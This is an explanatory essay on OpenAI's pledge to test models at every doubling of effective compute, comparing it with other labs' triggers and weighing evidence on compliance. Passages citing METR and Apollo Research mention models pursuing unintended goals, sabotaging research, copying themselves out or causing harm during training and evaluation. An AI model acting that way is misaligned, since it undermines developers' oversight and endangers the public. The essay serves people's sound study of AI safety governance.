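# OpenAI's pledge to evaluate its models at every doubling of effective compute

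## What OpenAI promised in December 2023

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's set of rules for testing whether its most capable AI models could cause catastrophic harm and for deciding how to respond to the results. The first version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) ("the Beta"), came out on 18 December 2023. Researchers call such documents frontier safety policies. Anthropic (2023), a rival developer, had issued its own, the Responsible Scaling Policy, three months earlier. In the Beta, OpenAI promised to run its tests whenever a model's "effective compute" had more than doubled. Effective compute is a measure of training that combines the computing power used with gains in algorithmic efficiency. This promise, the doubling trigger, was OpenAI's most concrete statement about when it would test, and it is missing from the revised framework of April 2025.

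OpenAI defined catastrophic risk as anything that could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, or kill or severely harm many people. The Beta tracked four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy, meaning a model's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and do AI research unaided. In each category a model would be rated low, medium, high or critical. For example, a model rates medium if it gives experts meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, high if it gives such help to anyone who has taken an introductory biology course, and critical if it enables anyone at all to create one. OpenAI would rate each model before and after adding safeguards, which it called mitigations. It would release only models that scored medium or below after mitigation, and continue developing only those that scored high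 or below. It would also have to tighten security against theft of any model that scored high before mitigation.

### Why test before training has finished

The limit on development already requires early testing. A company that promises to stop developing a model at the critical risk level has to know the model's risk level during development, and testing just before release would be too late. OpenAI also wrote that sufficient mitigations had to exist "by the time we reach that risk level in our capability development".

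METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) also makes a more general argument. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, contrasts them with cars and children's toys, which mostly pose a danger once customers have them. Thieves can steal an unreleased model, and employees can misuse it. The model may also pursue goals nobody intended, sabotaging research or copying itself to outside computers, and METR thinks this could happen even during training. A company can end the public's misuse of a model by withdrawing the service, but the model remains worth stealing for as long as it exists. Still, the minimum METR proposed was testing before widespread use inside the company, which is much less than testing at every doubling.

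The case for testing at fixed intervals comes from Anthropic, whose policy describes the problem of overshoot, in which a company intends to stop short of a dangerous level of capability but discovers after the training run that the model passed it some time earlier. Regular tests limit how far past that level the model can get. They are difficult to carry out, however, because serious tests take time and usually need fine-tuning (extra training that brings out a particular ability), and a half-trained model may perform worse than its eventual abilities would suggest.

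Some evaluators now make a stronger claim. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the testing organisation Apollo Research, wrote in a post that "a smart misaligned model will cause harm during training or internal evals already" (quoted in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026).

### How effective compute works

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defines training compute as the total number of operations a computer performs to train a model. Training compute alone understates progress, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from fewer operations. Hernandez and Brown, then at OpenAI, measured this effect in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). They found that by 2019, matching the accuracy of AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, took 44 times less compute than training AlexNet had, so algorithmic efficiency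 had doubled about every 16 months.

The two kinds of progress multiply: a developer has more operations to spend, and each one achieves more. Hernandez and Brown estimated that the compute in the largest experiments grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018 while efficiency grew 25-fold, so that effective compute grew 7.5 million-fold. They called this part of their paper speculative, but the arithmetic behind it is simple:

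effective compute = computing power used × algorithmic efficiency relative to a reference method

If OpenAI trains a model with 1.6 times the raw compute of the last one it tested, using methods that are 1.3 times as efficient, effective compute rises by a factor of 1.6 × 1.3 = 2.08. That is more than a doubling, so the pledge calls for a new evaluation even though raw compute rose by only 60 percent.

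Engineers can count operations, but they have to infer efficiency. The usual route is through the model's loss, a number for how badly it predicts text that was not in its training data (lower is better). With a fixed method, loss falls along a regular curve as compute grows. A developer can therefore train a series of small models with one reference method, record the compute *C* and the loss *L* of each, and fit a curve of the form

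*L* = *L*₀ + *a* · *C*^(−*b*)

where *L*₀ is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes, and *a* and *b* are constants taken from the data. The developer then measures the new model's loss on the same text and looks up how much compute the reference method would have needed to get there:

*C*(effective) = (*a* / (*L*(new) − *L*₀))^(1/*b*)

In the example above, the curve would give 2.08 units of compute. The run used 1.6, so efficiency improved by a factor of 1.3. Developers can also apply this procedure to a checkpoint, a saved copy of a model partway through training, to track effective compute during a run. The result is an average over all kinds of text. A company can use it to decide when to test for bioweapons skills, but it can't replace the test.

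### Two wordings of one promise

OpenAI stated the promise on page 13 of the Beta's PDF and again, in different words, in a summary on its website. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quoted the summary at length in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*.

| | The Beta, page 13 | Web summary, as quoted by Mowshowitz |
|---|---|---|
| How often | "as often as needed to catch any non-trivial capability change" | "at every 2x effective compute increase" |
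| At what stage | "before, during, and after training" | "during training runs" |
| Place of the doubling | "This would include whenever there is a >2x effective compute increase" | the only interval given |
| Other occasions | a "major algorithmic breakthrough" | none |

In the PDF, the doubling is one instance of a wider duty to test "as often as needed". That duty is more demanding if taken seriously, since a better prompting technique can change what a model can do without any new training. But only someone inside the company can judge what it required in a given month. The web sentence covers less ground but is much easier to check, at least in principle, because it ties testing to every doubling. Both versions support the same minimum, a round of tests each time effective compute more than doubles during training.

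Elsewhere in the PDF, OpenAI described the frequency of evaluations differently. In the governance chapter, it referred to "periodic evaluations (e.g., of checkpoints) during model training" without saying how often they would happen. In a hypothetical scenario near the end, the testing team continues its "regular monthly evaluations". OpenAI did not explain how these descriptions fit with evaluating at every doubling of effective compute.

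### What the text left open

The Beta does not define effective compute, which matters because the quantity depends on the choice of reference method. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared transformers, the design behind today's language models, with older LSTMs. The transformer's advantage was about 8-fold at a modest level of performance and 29-fold at a better one, so there was no single efficiency figure to multiply by. They also found that the gains from different improvements overlap. Multiplying the separately measured gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over the LSTM, but the improvements together delivered only 7.9-fold. Their models were tiny by industry standards, so the exact figures should not be applied to OpenAI's. But much smaller errors can affect whether a model crosses a threshold of two. If the 1.3 in the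 worked example came from multiplying separate gains, and the true combined figure was 1.2, effective compute rose by a factor of 1.92 and no test was due.

OpenAI also did not specify the baseline for each doubling. If the count restarts after each test, a training run that ends at ten times the effective compute of the last model tested would need tests at 2, 4 and 8 times the old level, or roughly 20, 40 and 80 percent of the way through. If the comparison is always with the previous finished model, one test just after the 2x mark might satisfy the wording, and effective compute could then grow fivefold without another. If each model is compared only with its immediate predecessor, two successive upgrades of 1.9 times each would never require a test, even though together they raise effective compute 3.6-fold. The text does not settle the point, but restarting the count after each test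 is the natural sense of "every 2x" and the only one of these readings that fits the stated aim of catching any non-trivial change.

It is also unclear which training counts. *Training Compute Thresholds* recommends counting only pre-training, the large initial run, because re-measuring after each round of fine-tuning would be impractical. Under that rule, a model could improve a great deal through later training without coming near a doubling. OpenAI would still have a general duty to catch capability changes, but the doubling pledge would not require a new evaluation.

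The pledge was also unclear about how much testing each doubling required. The sentence about doublings refers to "these evaluations", which the preceding sentences describe as tests on base models with tailored prompts and on versions fine-tuned for the particular misuse, with no safeguards in place. Read literally, the pledge required the full set at every doubling, including the tests on specially fine-tuned models. That would be expensive, and a company might reasonably run quick checks at most checkpoints and save the full set for when those checks raised concern. Anthropic expressly allowed this kind of staged testing. OpenAI neither allowed it nor ruled it out, and did not say whether training would pause during testing.

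### What an outsider could expect to see

Most of the reporting OpenAI promised in the Beta was internal. Its Preparedness team, which runs the tests, would send a monthly report to the company's leadership, its board of directors and the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal body that reviews the evidence and recommends action. The chair of the SAG, the leadership or the board could change how often the report was sent. The board could see reports and decisions, and staff could see them with redactions.

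OpenAI also promised to keep a frequently updated scorecard showing each category's risk level before and after mitigation. The Beta's scorecard was a template, with "X%" where results would go. Independent third parties would audit the scorecard evaluations by reproducing the findings or reviewing the methods. The SAG would set how often these audits happened, and OpenAI's leadership or board could also request them. OpenAI did not promise to publish the audits.

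To check whether OpenAI tested a model at every doubling, an outsider would need the date of each round of tests, the model's effective compute at that point, and the baseline from which doublings were counted. OpenAI did not promise to publish any of these. A scorecard could show that a finished model rated medium on cybersecurity without showing whether anyone had tested it at 20 or 40 percent of its training.

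### First reactions

Early readers took the pledge to evaluate at every doubling as a firm commitment. Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety policies, summarised it as dangerous capability evaluations *at least* at every doubling, with fine-tuning for the dangerous capabilities each time, a strict reading of both the schedule and the fine-tuning. Mowshowitz also thought it covered every doubling and called that "great", since Anthropic had committed only to a test at every fourfold increase. He inferred from OpenAI's talk of pushing models "to their limits" that the company would try to draw out a model's full abilities each time, which he said would be slow and expensive. He would have preferred that OpenAI also commit to publishing the reports.

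In its feedback to OpenAI, SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, gave a technical reason for preferring the shorter interval. Earlier research had found that in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, can emerge fully over a fivefold increase in compute. A dangerous ability might emerge fully over a threefold increase or less, and tests at fourfold intervals could miss it. This extrapolates from one general-purpose skill, but it shows what the interval is for. Over a fivefold increase, a model would be tested twice if tests came at every doubling, but only once if they came at every quadrupling.

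The criticism was about what could happen between tests. Stein-Perlman pointed out that OpenAI had no real equivalent of Anthropic's safety buffer, a margin that makes a test trigger a warning before a model reaches the dangerous level. OpenAI offered forecasts of future risk instead. Without a buffer, a model could test just below the critical level, reach it soon afterwards and keep training until the next test. Mowshowitz argued that a model should spend no time at the critical level, even in training, so OpenAI should stop when further training *might* take it there. *Scaling AI Safely*, a review from the Federation of American Scientists, judged OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies worth having but "underspecified" and "insufficiently conservative".

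Stein-Perlman first called the Beta good news for AI safety, but a day later he withdrew most of the praise. He worried that OpenAI had set the "high" and "critical" levels so far up that a model might be able to kill everyone without reaching "critical" in any category. He did not object to the frequency of the tests.

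## How the trigger compared with other companies' triggers

Sixteen companies agreed at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 to publish rules for managing severe risks from their most advanced models. Three of them, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, already had detailed policies. That August, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) compared the three. OpenAI would test whenever effective compute had more than doubled. Anthropic would test after every fourfold increase, "including if this occurs mid-training", and also every three months. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework said the company was "aiming to" test at every sixfold increase and for every three months of fine-tuning progress.

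### Whether OpenAI also had a calendar rule

According to METR, all three policies required tests both after significant increases in effective compute and "at regular intervals", to catch gains from fine-tuning or from better ways of drawing out a model's abilities. This is accurate for Anthropic, but Google DeepMind's policy stated an aim rather than a requirement. The passage METR quoted from OpenAI's Beta includes a promise to test "as often as needed" but gives no time interval.

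Elsewhere, the Beta mentions monthly reports and evaluations but does not require testing at fixed intervals. The Preparedness team could issue its monthly report without running new tests. The monthly evaluations in the hypothetical scenario suggest that OpenAI expected to test about once a month, but not that it had committed to doing so. OpenAI did have to test when a model improved without new training, but it had no deadline for those tests. METR's March 2025 edition does not include its earlier sentence about regular intervals.

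### Counting the tests

Suppose a company tests each time effective compute has grown by a factor *g* since the last test. Over a total rise of *R*, the number of tests is log *R* / log *g*, rounded down. For a 100-fold rise:

| Trigger | Tests fall at | Number of tests | Growth after the last test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x (OpenAI) | 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 | 6 | 1.6x |
| 4x (Anthropic) | 4, 16, 64 | 3 | 1.6x |
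| 6x (Google DeepMind) | 6, 36 | 2 | 2.8x |

OpenAI's trigger required twice as many tests as Anthropic's and about 2.6 times as many as Google DeepMind's. If a training run ends at ten times the effective compute of the last model tested, OpenAI's trigger fires three times during the run. Anthropic's fires once, about 40 percent of the way through, and Google DeepMind's fires once, at about 60 percent.

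These counts assume that the three companies measured the same thing, which they may not have. Anthropic defined effective compute as roughly the compute a model would have needed without improvements in technique, and tracked it through measures such as the model's loss. Google DeepMind combined model size, amount of data, algorithmic progress and compute into one figure, and estimated that a sixfold rise meant a model 2 to 2.5 times as large. (If the training data grows in step with the model, compute rises with the square of the model's size, and the square root of 6 is about 2.4.) OpenAI gave no definition. A twofold rise on one measure could be close to a threefold rise on another, but different measures probably don't account for the whole gap between twofold and sixfold.

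### Why the smallest number was not automatically the strictest rule

Calendar rules can change which company must test more often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an example in which effective compute grows ninefold in a year, because compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple. At that pace, effective compute doubles every 3.8 months and takes about 25 months to rise 100-fold. OpenAI's trigger still requires six tests in that time. Anthropic's original three-month rule requires eight, plus any that its 4x trigger adds.

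In practice, effective compute grows unevenly. It climbs steeply during a large training run and could double several times before the next quarterly test, so a compute trigger gives better protection during a run. Between runs, a company may spend months improving a finished model with fine-tuning, better prompts and new tools. These improvements may not amount to a doubling of effective compute, so a calendar rule is more likely to lead to a test of them.

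Anthropic and Google DeepMind also paired their wider gaps between tests with a safety buffer, which can be measured as the growth in effective compute needed to get from the alarm point to the dangerous level. If the buffer is at least as large as the gap, no model should cross the dangerous level unnoticed. Anthropic's first policy had a sixfold buffer and a fourfold gap. A model just below the alarm point at one test would need to grow a little more than sixfold to reach the dangerous level. By the next test it would have grown fourfold and set off the alarm, while still about 1.5-fold short of the dangerous level.

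Google DeepMind didn't specify the size of its buffer. It said only that its "early warning evaluations" would flag a model that might reach a dangerous level before the next round. With a sixfold gap between rounds, that implies at least a sixfold buffer. OpenAI had the smallest gap but relied on forecasts instead of a buffer. If a forecast was wrong, a model could cross the critical level just after a test and nearly double its effective compute before the next test was due.

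The companies also bound themselves to different degrees. Anthropic wrote that it "will conduct" its evaluations, so a missed test would be a breach. Google DeepMind said only that it was aiming to test at each sixfold increase in effective compute, so it could miss one without breaking its commitment. OpenAI's wording was closer to Anthropic's. OpenAI said that it "will be running" evaluations and that this "would include" every doubling.

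On paper, Anthropic had the more protective package in 2024 if the buffer worked as described, even though its trigger was a fourfold increase in effective compute and OpenAI's was a doubling.

### Anthropic's missed deadline

In October 2024 Anthropic published a review of its first year under the policy and listed where it had fallen short. Its most recent evaluations had finished three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests had omitted basic techniques for improving a model's performance, such as asking it to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Staff had also replaced the autonomy tasks named in the policy without updating the policy, although an ambiguous clause may have required an update. In one domain, the tests had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic said its techniques could not give confident predictions of that kind, so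 it had relied on observation and rough estimates. It judged that these lapses had posed minimal risk at most.

The three-day delay was trivial, and Anthropic said it had improved the tests. Anthropic could report the lapse so exactly only because its rule set a deadline that staff could check against a calendar. The admission about the buffer matters more for the comparison with OpenAI, because the buffer made a fourfold gap in effective compute between tests defensible. If nobody can say how far a model is from danger, frequent testing becomes more valuable, which favours OpenAI's doubling trigger.

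Anthropic revised its policy that same month. It kept the 4x trigger but extended the calendar interval from three months to six because, it said, the shorter interval had forced teams to prioritise frequent evaluations over thorough ones and better methods. It also replaced the sixfold buffer with a general requirement to estimate informally how further scaling would affect a model's abilities. The explanation for the longer interval is plausible, although the company relaxed the rule just after missing it. At ninefold growth a year, effective compute doubles every 3.8 months, so running the full set of tests at each doubling would have put OpenAI's teams under much the same strain.

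Under the revision, Anthropic would also compare each model with the last one that had undergone a comprehensive assessment, so a series of small upgrades could not escape testing indefinitely. The Beta had left the basis for comparison open. But the longer interval meant that Anthropic would now test less often than OpenAI, reversing the earlier order. At ninefold growth a year, effective compute triples in six months, so the calendar rule would always require an assessment before the 4x trigger did. Over a 100-fold rise, Anthropic would carry out four comprehensive assessments, compared with OpenAI's six.

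### METR's later editions

By the time METR's March 2025 *Common Elements* came out, twelve companies had policies. OpenAI's trigger was unchanged, and METR quoted the same sentence from the Beta. Google DeepMind had removed the numbers from its trigger. In version 2.0 of its framework, it said it intended to test its most powerful models "regularly". It kept the early warning tests, and said it might run them more often or change their alarm threshold if progress began to outrun the safety buffer. This is a sensible way to run a buffer, but without a stated interval, outsiders can't check whether the company is testing as often as it should.

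Two of the new policies scheduled tests by the calendar. Naver, a South Korean internet company, set a goal of testing every quarter, or sooner if a system's performance had increased sixfold. It suggested the amount of computing as an indicator of performance, so its trigger resembled Google DeepMind's original one. Microsoft, which named no multiple, promised a quick screening during pre-training, after pre-training and before deployment. It would repeat the screening at least every six months to pick up later gains, and run deeper tests on any model that showed frontier capabilities. Of the policies METR quoted on this subject, only OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Naver's still tied testing to a stated multiple, and OpenAI's multiple was the smallest.

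OpenAI had dropped its doubling trigger by METR's December 2025 edition. METR still counted OpenAI among nine companies whose policies include "evaluation frequency", the same total as in March, and quoted a passage from the new framework about which deployments it covers. METR defines that element as concrete timelines for when and how often a company must test, but it applied the definition generously. Meta joined the list between the two editions, and the passage METR quoted from Meta's policy describes tests on a first checkpoint and further tests if the results warrant them. xAI dropped off the list after qualifying in March with a sentence in a draft saying that it intended to test future models before public deployment.

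The count of nine thus includes companies whose policies address when tests take place, regardless of how often the tests happen, how firmly each company has committed to them, or whether it carried them out. A company could replace a numerical trigger with a general description and stay on the list, as both OpenAI and Google DeepMind did.

### What became of the numbers

The table gives each company's most specific rule and the latest known position.

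| Company | Compute or performance trigger | Calendar rule | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | More than 2x | None | Trigger absent since April 2025 |
| Anthropic | 4x | Every 3 months, then every 6 | No 4x trigger in the policy of July 2026; a public risk report every 3–6 months |
| Google DeepMind | Aim of 6x | Aim of every 3 months of fine-tuning progress | No number in version 3.0, the text METR quoted in December 2025 |
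| Naver | Goal of 6x, measured in performance | Goal of every quarter | Still in METR's December 2025 edition |
| Microsoft | None | At least every 6 months | Still in METR's December 2025 edition |

In version 3.0, Google DeepMind stopped tying risk assessments to growth in compute and tied them to releases and measured performance instead. It assesses each new frontier model for its first external deployment, and later versions if they show meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. It runs evaluations, including automated benchmarks, to find out whether they do. It says the end of a pre-training or post-training run "may" trigger these evaluations, so testing at that stage is optional, and it specifies no test for the middle of a run.

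Anthropic's 4x trigger lasted longer than OpenAI's. It was still in force in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which METR quoted in December 2025. In version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026, it appears only in the changelog's account of the 2024 revision. The changelog records no such removal in the four revisions after version 3.0, a comprehensive rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026, so Anthropic almost certainly removed the trigger in that version.

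Anthropic's main recurring duty is now to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report must include capability evaluations for every publicly deployed model, and for internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those already covered. Anthropic must also produce an analysis between reports if it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public, or if it finds that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks. In the second case, it has 30 days to publish.

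This schedule is better for outsiders than the old one because they can see whether a report has appeared. But it starts from models already in use, and it doesn't require a test when a model still in training reaches some multiple of its predecessor's effective compute. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among the limitations of its analysis that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale".

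## Whether OpenAI tested at each doubling

OpenAI's pledge to test at every doubling of effective compute stood for just under sixteen months, from 18 December 2023 to 15 April 2025. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI kept it, because matching tests to doublings requires the effective compute, date and checkpoint for each round of tests, and OpenAI has published only fragments of these records. The closest it came to giving a compute figure was saying that GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4's "computational efficiency" more than tenfold. It gave dates for some work by outside testers, but not for its own tests during training. It named one checkpoint, a nearly finished version of o3-mini.

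The rest of the evidence comes from journalists, former staff and OpenAI's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. It bears on whether OpenAI tested a model before release, whether it tested during training, and whether it tested every time effective compute more than doubled. These questions are separate because a company could test every model before release but none during training, or test during training but let effective compute triple between tests.

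| Release | Tests before release | Tests during training | Rise in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Yes, in a single week | Yes, according to OpenAI | Unknown |
| o1, December 2024 | Yes, on an earlier checkpoint | Stage of that checkpoint unknown | Unknown |
| o3-mini, January 2025 | Yes | Yes, according to OpenAI | Unknown |
| Deep research, February 2025 | Yes | Yes, according to OpenAI | Unknown |
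| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | Yes | Yes, automated tests, according to OpenAI | Probably tenfold or more over GPT-4 |
| GPT-4.1, April 2025 | No published findings | No published findings | Unknown |

### GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, it said it had run automated and human evaluations throughout training. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), published on 8 August, describes evaluations "throughout model training and development, including a final sweep before model launch". Some tests used specially trained versions of the model. In one study, experts and novices answered questions about creating biological threats, some with help from a research-only GPT-4o trained not to refuse. This is the kind of test the Beta called for. But OpenAI did not say how many rounds of evaluation it ran during training, and its published results do not show how scores changed over that period.

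The card does give dates for the work of more than 100 outside red teamers, whom OpenAI recruited to look for harmful behaviour. They used snapshots of the model from early March to late June 2024, and the first ten worked on early checkpoints still in development. But they mainly tested the new voice features, and their work was separate from the Preparedness tests.

GPT-4o may never have reached the doubling threshold. OpenAI reported in the GPT-4o system card that the model matched GPT-4 Turbo, an earlier model, on English text and code. Developers infer effective compute from how well a model predicts text, so similar performance is some evidence of only a modest rise. The evidence is weak because GPT-4o also learned to handle sound and OpenAI published no compute figure for it. The card also states that most effective testing and mitigation happens after pre-training. This is reasonable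 for misuse by customers, but it fits poorly with a threshold that models cross mainly during pre-training.

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed the tests just before release into one week to meet a May launch date, and had invited staff to a launch party before testing began. Three anonymous sources said members of the safety team felt pressured to hurry, and one of the sources said, "We basically failed at the process." A representative of the Preparedness team conceded that the timing had been "squeezed" but said a week was enough to complete the tests. OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners" and had committed to allowing more time in future.

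This account is about testing before release, but it also indicates, in OpenAI's favor, that the Preparedness team had tested at least one earlier version of GPT-4o. In April, the team and company leaders had agreed that OpenAI would launch that version if tests of the later one turned up anything alarming. The representative did not say how much training separated the two versions.

OpenAI was also slow to publish the scorecard it had promised in the Beta. At launch it said only that GPT-4o scored no higher than medium in any category. In late July it posted a "Risk Scorecard" on its website with a single overall rating. It didn't publish the ratings for each category, which were medium for persuasion and low for everything else, until the system card came out 87 days after launch. Stein-Perlman, who had complained repeatedly about the omission, welcomed the card. The delay was a failure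 of reporting, and it doesn't show whether OpenAI ran the tests on time.

### When an earlier checkpoint is good enough

Stein-Perlman was less troubled by the rush than the Post's sources were. He argued that a company need not test the final model if it has tested a recent version and has a large enough safety buffer. OpenAI had no such buffer, so he thought its safety plan depended on testing the final model well.

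He then qualified this, saying that OpenAI had explicitly committed to testing at every doubling but had perhaps only strongly suggested that it would test every final model, by saying it would deploy only models scoring medium or below. The ambiguity hardly mattered for GPT-4o, because OpenAI said it had evaluated GPT-4o itself and not just a predecessor.

For pre-training, the arithmetic supports him. If efficiency stays constant during a run, the finished model has only 1.11 times the effective compute of a checkpoint taken 90 percent of the way through, far short of a doubling. But a commenter replied that the important gap is usually in post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that come after the large initial run. The version that testers see might have had 80 percent of its pre-training and 70 percent of its post-training, and the missing post-training might be significant.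 A rule based on effective compute would probably miss that difference, and could not catch it if only pre-training counts.

### o1, o3-mini and deep research

OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, on 5 December 2024. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* describes joint tests that the American and British AI safety institutes ran before the release. OpenAI's own Preparedness results came from an earlier checkpoint, according to an employee who posts as Roon. He said that this checkpoint was worse at following instructions than the launched model, that the evaluations were meant to certify that models were not dangerous, and that rapid progress meant OpenAI had to write more system cards. Mowshowitz objected in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* that the published results therefore came from a substantially worse model than the one customers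 received.

That is a fair complaint about testing before release, but whether the pledge required another evaluation depends on how much effective compute grew between the checkpoint and the launched model. A doubling seems unlikely because better instruction-following usually comes from post-training, but OpenAI published nothing that would settle the question.

OpenAI was more precise about o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model released on 31 January 2025. In the system card, OpenAI (2025) reported running the red teaming and two persuasion studies with human participants on a near-final checkpoint, and all other evaluations on the launched model. The two versions shared a base model and differed by small improvements in post-training. The checkpoint existed by 4 January, when a public contest to break its safeguards opened. It was unusual for OpenAI to publish both a checkpoint and a date,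 but both come from the last four weeks before release, when a doubling was least likely.

The o3-mini card and OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) also repeat the GPT-4o card's sentence about evaluations throughout training and development. The sentence may well describe a standing practice, but it contains nothing specific to any of the three models, and it would be true whether OpenAI tested twice during a training run or twenty times.

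Deep research, a tool that browses the web and writes reports, provides better evidence. It ran on an early version of o3, a larger reasoning model that OpenAI released in April. OpenAI therefore tested a close relative of o3 and published the results about seven weeks before o3 came out. It rated deep research medium in all four categories, the first time it had given a medium rating for cybersecurity. But OpenAI published these tests with a product release and did not connect them to any rise in effective compute.

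### GPT-4.5, the best test case

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025. It was a large step up in pre-training, the kind of growth the trigger was best suited to detect. In the system card, OpenAI (2025) called it the company's largest language model and said it improved on GPT-4's "computational efficiency by more than 10x". Taken literally, that phrase refers only to efficiency, but raw compute also rose. Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that the run needed more compute than a single cluster could supply.

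Outside estimates point to a similar scale. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had since left, put GPT-4.5's training compute at ten times GPT-4's, according to Willison's *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5*. Mark Chen of OpenAI, explaining the model's name to the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, spoke of what an order of magnitude more compute would achieve together with efficiency improvements. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, the blogger tmychow used reports about the hardware to calculate that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and noted that a comparison with GPT-4.5 should use effective compute because the models were two years apart. If Karpathy's tenfold figure covers only raw compute, effective compute rose by more than that. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* concludes that even the next numbered model took less compute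 to train than GPT-4.5.

The number of test rounds due depends on how much effective compute rose and which model is the baseline. Counting from GPT-4, a tenfold rise requires three rounds during the run. If raw compute and efficiency each rose tenfold, effective compute rose a hundredfold and six rounds were due. The number could be smaller counting from GPT-4o, which OpenAI had tested more recently. For example, if GPT-4o had twice GPT-4's effective compute, a model with ten times GPT-4's effective compute would have only five times GPT-4o's, and two rounds would be due.

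OpenAI's statement about testing GPT-4.5 is the strongest it made for any of these models. It wrote that it had run "automated preparedness evaluations throughout training and on early post-trained checkpoints", followed by a final automated sweep of the launched model. OpenAI distinguished tests during training from tests on later checkpoints, and no public evidence contradicts its account. If the tenfold figure is right, the three doublings fell at about 20, 40 and 80 percent of the run, and as few as five evenly spaced rounds of tests would have covered them all. If the hundredfold figure is right, the first three doublings fell within the first 8 percent of the run, and evenly spaced tests could easily have missed them.

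OpenAI probably met the promise for GPT-4.5 if automated tests were enough. They may not have been, because the Beta called for tests on versions fine-tuned for misuse, and OpenAI did not say that it had fine-tuned any checkpoint this way during the run. The biological risk results it published are for versions of the model before and after safety training. The earlier version scored 59 percent on questions about one stage of creating a biological threat, and the later one scored zero because it refused to answer. Scores for checkpoints at, for example, 40 and 80 percent of pre-training would have been much better evidence of whether OpenAI tested at each doubling.

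METR also tested an earlier checkpoint. It had seven days of access and could see a subset of OpenAI's internal results. In the card's section on METR's work, OpenAI acknowledged that testing a fully trained model gives outsiders only limited assurance, and that testing during development may be important.

Missing a test at one doubling would probably have done little harm in GPT-4.5's case. OpenAI reported that the model performed worse than o1, o3-mini and deep research on most of the Preparedness tests, so an unfinished version was unlikely to reach a dangerous level that OpenAI's other models had not.

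OpenAI also wrote in the original card that GPT-4.5 "is not a frontier model". Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* pointed out that the updated version omits this line. The label matters because OpenAI's web summary of the Beta, which Mowshowitz quoted, applied the doubling trigger to "all our frontier models". OpenAI did not use the label to avoid testing GPT-4.5, and in April its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* listed the model among the frontier releases for which it had published Preparedness findings.

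### GPT-4.1

OpenAI released GPT-4.1, a family of models that did well at programming, on 14 April 2025, the day before version 2 replaced the Beta. It published no system card for GPT-4.1. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, according to an excerpt published by AllSides (2025). But OpenAI had described GPT-4.5 in the same words and still published a system card for it.

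When CyberScoop later asked for clarification, OpenAI pointed to passages in the new framework and to a 2023 blog post about reserving safety-testing resources for models more powerful than the industry's frontier. The new framework is a weak defence because it is dated the day after GPT-4.1 was released. The argument that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model is stronger, since the web summary of the old framework also covered only frontier models.

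GPT-4.1's missing system card is mainly a transparency problem. OpenAI may have tested the model during training without publishing the results, or the model may never have come near a doubling of effective compute.

### Shortened testing and what the critics alleged

Three days before OpenAI released GPT-4.1, the Financial Times reported that the company had recently given staff and outside groups just days to evaluate its models. The report cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, GPT-4 was tested for six months, while testers of o3 had only days. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between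 speed and thoroughness.

A former member of OpenAI's technical staff also criticised the company for testing checkpoints. According to Outsource Accelerator's *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, this person called it "bad practice" to release a version other than the one tested. OpenAI answered that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. The criticism concerns the safety of the released product, but the doubling trigger required tests on checkpoints, so evidence that OpenAI tested them counts slightly in its favour here. Automation also helps because it makes tests easier to repeat during a run.

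Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, came closest to judging the doubling promise. He praised OpenAI for "committing to testing customised versions of their models" and said the public deserved to know if it was not following through. The Financial Times had reported that OpenAI had tested customised versions of only its older, less capable models. The Decoder noted that OpenAI's card for o3-mini gave a fine-tuned result on one biological task for GPT-4o but none for newer models. OpenAI replied that no standard required fine-tuning and that it documented its methods openly. If Adler's suspicion was right, OpenAI was leaving out tests that each round should include, which would breach a strict reading of the doubling promise even if every round came on time.

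Neither Adler nor the other critics accused OpenAI of skipping a test when effective compute doubled. Stein-Perlman objected to missing scorecards and unpublished evaluations, Mowshowitz to the o1 checkpoint, and the newspapers' sources to haste before release. Showing a breach would take evidence that effective compute more than doubled between two consecutive rounds of tests, such as internal records or testimony from a person who ran them. No such evidence is public, and nobody outside the company can show that OpenAI kept the promise. Andrew Strait, a former Google DeepMind researcher, made the general point to the Washington Post in 2024: "We have no meaningful assurances that internal policies are being faithfully followed".

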